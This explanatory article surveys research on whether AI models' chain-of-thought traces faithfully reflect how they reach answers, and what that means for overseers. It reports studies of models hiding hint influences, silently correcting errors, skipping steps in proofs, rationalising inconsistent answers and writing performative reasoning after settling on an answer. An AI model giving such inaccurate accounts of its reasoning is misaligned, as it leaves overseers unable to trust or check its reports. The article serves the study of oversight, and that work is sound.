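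An overseer who reads only the trace can tell whether the reasoning is sound, but not whether the answer is right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 63 with a sound trace and 37 with a flawed one, and that 60 of the first group and 15 of the second are right. An overseer who judges every trace perfectly and accepts only answers with sound traces will be right to accept 95% of the answers they accept, but 41% of the answers they reject will also be right.

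Faithfulness often doesn't matter in mathematics, because a sound and complete proof establishes its conclusion however the model found it. Faithfulness matters more when the trace isn't a complete proof, for instance because it relies on recalled facts that the overseer hasn't checked.

### Changing the trace

One test of faithfulness is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one version, they cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there.

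For example, in one question, 30% of Huhulians own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2% of all Huhulians. The model's answer depended on the line in the trace that gave the 24%. When the researchers changed that figure to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The scores below are roughly the average share of answers that changed, across all the places where the researchers intervened:

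| Questions | Trace cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without → with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

The model could answer easy science questions without a reasoning trace, so adding a mistake to the trace rarely changed its answer. On algebra questions, about half of the added mistakes changed the answer. On logic questions, the trace often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. Larger models were less faithful on most of the tasks.

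An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. The model may have ignored the trace, or noticed the mistake and corrected it, or the added sentence may not have contained a real mistake (the researchers estimated that at least 80% did). A model may also prefer certain answer letters. Bentham (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, adjusted a score of this kind for such preferences. Small models then looked much less unfaithful, and the adjusted score correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74). So the test may largely measure whether a model can do the task without written reasoning. That is still useful to an overseer, because errors in the written reasoning matter less when the model doesn't need it to answer.

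### Errors that a model corrects silently

A model may calculate a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, then use 13 in a later step without comment. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives this example and concludes that the final answer must come partly from computation outside the written steps.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, provoked such corrections deliberately. They took correct solutions to school maths problems by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B, changed one number in each, and let the model that wrote it continue from there. They then sorted the corrections by hand according to whether the model pointed out the error or used the right value without mentioning it. All three models corrected the error more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. With the larger error,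 GPT-4 pointed out more of the errors it corrected, whereas the other two models mainly made more corrections without mentioning the error.

The researchers also varied where the error appeared in tests of GPT-4. GPT-4 announced corrections most often when the wrong number was miscopied from earlier in the text, less often when it came from a new calculation, and least often when the wrong result appeared twice. This makes sense because a model can compare a miscopied number with the original but has to redo a calculation to check it. Silent corrections depended much less on the error's position. An overseer who relies on announced corrections will therefore learn about miscopied numbers more often than about faulty arithmetic.

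Inserted errors may not resemble a model's own, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) examines unedited solutions for errors that the model corrected without saying so. In one problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o called the number left y and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is zero. Two steps later it used 2 × 70 = 140 without mentioning the change.

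Cases like this were rare. Across five models, they made up at most 0.12% of right answers to GSM8K's school maths problems and between 0.2% and 2.1% on harder maths and physics. Some of the flagged steps were hardly mistakes. In one, Llama wrote that a person must stand at least one foot beyond the reach of a dragon's flames, but did not use this later in its solution. Arcuschin and colleagues treat the search as a negative result. The problems were public before the models' training ended, so a model that wrote a wrong line may have reached the right answer from memory.

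They found a more serious pattern in problems from the Putnam competition, where models sometimes reached the right answer by skipping the argument. One problem asks for which n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c with 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, saw that it failed, and said that after "careful examination" only n = 1 works. The answer is right, but one failed example does not rule out the other cases. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems with confirmed shortcuts, 65% contained a shortcut again, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Reasoning models took shortcuts less often.

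A step checker can catch such a shortcut because the gap is visible. But the trace doesn't show where the right answer came from.

### Influences missing from the trace

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a known influence on its answer. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favours option A, and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted option. The written reasoning often didn't mention the hint.

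The omission shows that the trace is incomplete, but the written steps may still have shaped the answer. A hint at option A might lead a model to write arguments for A, and those arguments might then lead it to choose A. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) tested this with causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate stage. It found that even unmentioned hints can change the answer through the trace. The paper also replaced traces that failed the hint test with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been using the trace.

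Arcuschin and colleagues avoided hints by asking the same question in both directions. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it compared hemispheres and answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart, and answered no. Each trace looks reasonable by itself, but the two answers can't both be right.

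The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was much less accurate in one direction and its errors followed a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o mini.

These pairs complicate the division between missing knowledge and faulty reasoning. In a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts. A model might give a film one release date in one direction and another date in the other. An overseer who saw only the second trace would think the model lacked the fact, although it had stated the date correctly in the first. In another 18%, only the argument differed. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls. But they could partly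 predict the lean towards yes or no from the hidden states before the reasoning began, which suggests that at least some of the facts followed from the answer.

A model's account of a calculation can be wrong even when the result is right. Anthropic asked Claude how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, and Claude described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. But when Anthropic traced the model's features, it found that one path estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and the model combines the two. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. If the rough estimate came out ten too low, the model would answer 85, and an overseer who checked its description of carrying would find nothing wrong with the method.

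Claude gave this explanation afterwards. If a model writes the carry down as it works, the carry can become part of the calculation. Anthropic found that Claude's written reasoning only sometimes reflected how it reached its answer. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its features represented the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no sign of. When it had a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

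### Answers settled before the reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how early a model settles on its answer. They tested the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions take several steps to answer.

At points throughout each trace, the researchers predicted the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the hidden states up to that point, they made the model answer immediately, and they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and name an answer only if the text already indicated one. The probe had to combine the hidden states of many tokens, because probes that used one token at a time did little better than chance.

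On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the reader could find an answer in the text. On the science questions, all three methods started out much less accurate and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the trace. A difference near zero means that the text and the model's internal state gained information at the same pace:

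| Comparison with the reader | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, probe | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| gpt-oss-120b, forced answer | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The contrast is strong for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for gpt-oss, which still had a considerable gap on the hard questions. The researchers call reasoning performative when the model has already settled on an answer but the text doesn't show it. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted an answer with over 90% confidence from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

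Much of the later text was unnecessary. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the model's accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, they had to lower the threshold to 80% to save half the tokens with the same loss of accuracy.

The difference between the question sets may come more from difficulty than from recall. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the answers to the same MMLU questions became readable later, and the gap between probe and text was smaller. The difference seems to depend on whether a particular model has to work the answer out. A maths problem whose answer the model has memorised would probably look like a recall question.

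These results suggest that traces are better for finding process errors than knowledge errors. If a model recalls a false fact, it may have done so before writing anything, and the deliberation that follows can look just as careful as it would for a true one. The probe wouldn't help either, since it predicts the model's answer whether or not that answer is right, so looking the fact up is the better check. If the model has to build its answer step by step, more of the possible errors are visible in the trace. Boppana and colleagues didn't sort errors by cause, so this still needs a direct test.

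### What backtracking reveals

Boppana and colleagues also tested whether a model's apparent changes of mind are genuine. They used Gemini to mark every step where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These traces had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the other traces.

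The paper's summary makes the stronger claim that these moments occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in belief. A ratio of about two to one is useful but moderate evidence. Suppose a trace has 20 steps and the moments occur independently at these rates. Before reading it, the chance that the model was unsettled at some point is 59%. That chance rises to 72% if the trace contains at least one change of mind, and falls only to 46% if it contains none.

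Reconsiderations in the text didn't consistently line up with jumps in the probe's confidence. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, they were about twice as likely in the ten steps after a jump. There was no such pattern on GPQA-Diamond, and in gpt-oss the reconsiderations seemed to come before the jump. The results also depended on the length of the window. Sometimes the two coincided, as on a question about Python 3, where DeepSeek-R1 first favoured an answer that was right for Python 2, then noticed the difference at step 38, and the probe's prediction shifted at about the same time. But an overseer can't assume that a "wait" in the text marks the step where the model changed its mind.

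### When a model needs to write

A model can take in a simple hint within a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, used harder hints. The researchers chose maths problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts and whose answers were whole numbers, which made guessing impractical. They then gave the model one of 131 clues to the answer. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of placeholder text plus 4,002, so the model had to count 54 characters and add the numbers to get 4,056.

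They counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model almost never worked it out when it had to answer immediately. They examined 21,272 traces with such clues, from two Claude models and Qwen3-235B, and found only three where the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

This standard is lenient, since a model passes if it does the sums on the page, even if it claims to have seen the numbers in a dream. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, the traces weren't reliably faithful, even for complex clues. The lenient standard is more relevant to an overseer looking for process errors, who needs to check the sums. A more serious limitation is that METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

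METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the traces without seeing the clues and decide which problems the model had really solved. It caught 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of the others. But if only 1% of traces used a clue, about four in five of the traces it flagged would be false alarms. The task is also easier than finding a slip in the reasoning. A trace that solves a hard problem looks very different from one that counts characters, while a dropped hundred changes only one line.

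*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a blog post by nostalgebraist, makes a similar point. It accepts that traces don't always reflect how a model solved a problem, but argues that people conclude much more from this than it supports. In Arcuschin and colleagues' summary, the post argues that other ways of explaining a model have similar problems and produce less expressive explanations.

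METR's result depends on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Redwood Research's measurements show that this ability is growing, so later models may not need to write out steps that current models must.

### Right answers and sound proofs

A faithful trace can still contain bad reasoning, so researchers have also compared how often models answer correctly with how often they can justify their answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses abstract logic problems that require no knowledge of the world. In one task, models had to say whether each of 300 short proofs was correct and identify the first error in any that wasn't. Half of the proofs were flawed.

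| Model | Right verdict | Right verdict and right error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% |

Only flawed proofs have an error to identify, so the gap between the columns should come entirely from them. Because they make up half the set, the gap is twice as large when measured as a share of flawed proofs alone. GPT-4o, whose verdicts were no more accurate than chance, therefore rejected about 56% of the flawed proofs for the wrong reason, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

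Earlier research had found that the gap between right answers and right reasoning widens as models grow. Arkoudas and Batzoglou find that it narrows, and they think the best models rely less on superficial patterns. They attribute part of the narrowing to a ceiling effect, because models that already identify nearly every error have little to gain from an easier task.

When models wrote proofs themselves, the gap was often larger. A strict checker accepted 93% of Claude Opus 4.5's proofs and 60% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. When the checker repaired small slips, the figures rose to 99% and 94%. Gemini usually had a workable plan but made errors carrying it out. Models also often rejected their own faulty inferences when shown them in isolation, as Claude did with its Putnam shortcut.

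Even an accepted proof can leave out most of the reasoning. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models write proofs about computer programs and may assume some claims, which a separate solver then checks. Two models, Sol and Luna, passed the same 146 tasks. Sol proved 93 of them without assumptions, while Luna proved only two that way. Luna's assumptions covered 77% of the program statements, compared with 7% for Sol. The solver confirmed those assumptions, so the proofs were accepted, but they showed little of how Luna would have justified the assumed claims.

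The failed proofs also differed in their errors. Luna mostly made errors in connecting valid claims, while another model, GLM, mostly assumed false claims. An overseer would want to check the inferences in Luna's proofs and the premises in GLM's.

### Judging doubt from a trace

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a reasoning trace is more useful for casting doubt on an answer than for confirming it. An invalid step or a contradiction is a reason to check further, though some answers with flawed traces are right. Backtracking and hedging are weaker signs of a problem, and hedging phrases didn't help Yoon and colleagues' model identify its errors.

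A reasoning trace without signs of doubt is weak evidence that the answer is right, partly because a model that reasons for longer can stop admitting that it doesn't know. With a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to choose yes or no at least once in ten runs on 27% of Arcuschin and colleagues' questions. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the model sometimes invented reasons for an answer instead. The model had declined at least once with the smaller budget on about 80% of the question pairs that were unfaithful with the larger one.

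Users of many recent commercial models see only a summary of the reasoning trace. A summary can leave out hesitations and small arithmetic steps, so a smooth summary should reassure an overseer even less than a smooth trace.

An overseer can test how much a trace matters by having the model answer the question several times without written reasoning. If every answer matches the one it reached with the trace, the trace probably had little influence, and looking up the facts is likely to be more useful than checking the steps. If the answers vary or differ from the written one, the model probably needed the trace, and the steps are worth checking closely. When the question is a comparison, the overseer can also ask it in reverse, a quick check that can expose a problem that isn't visible in either trace alone.
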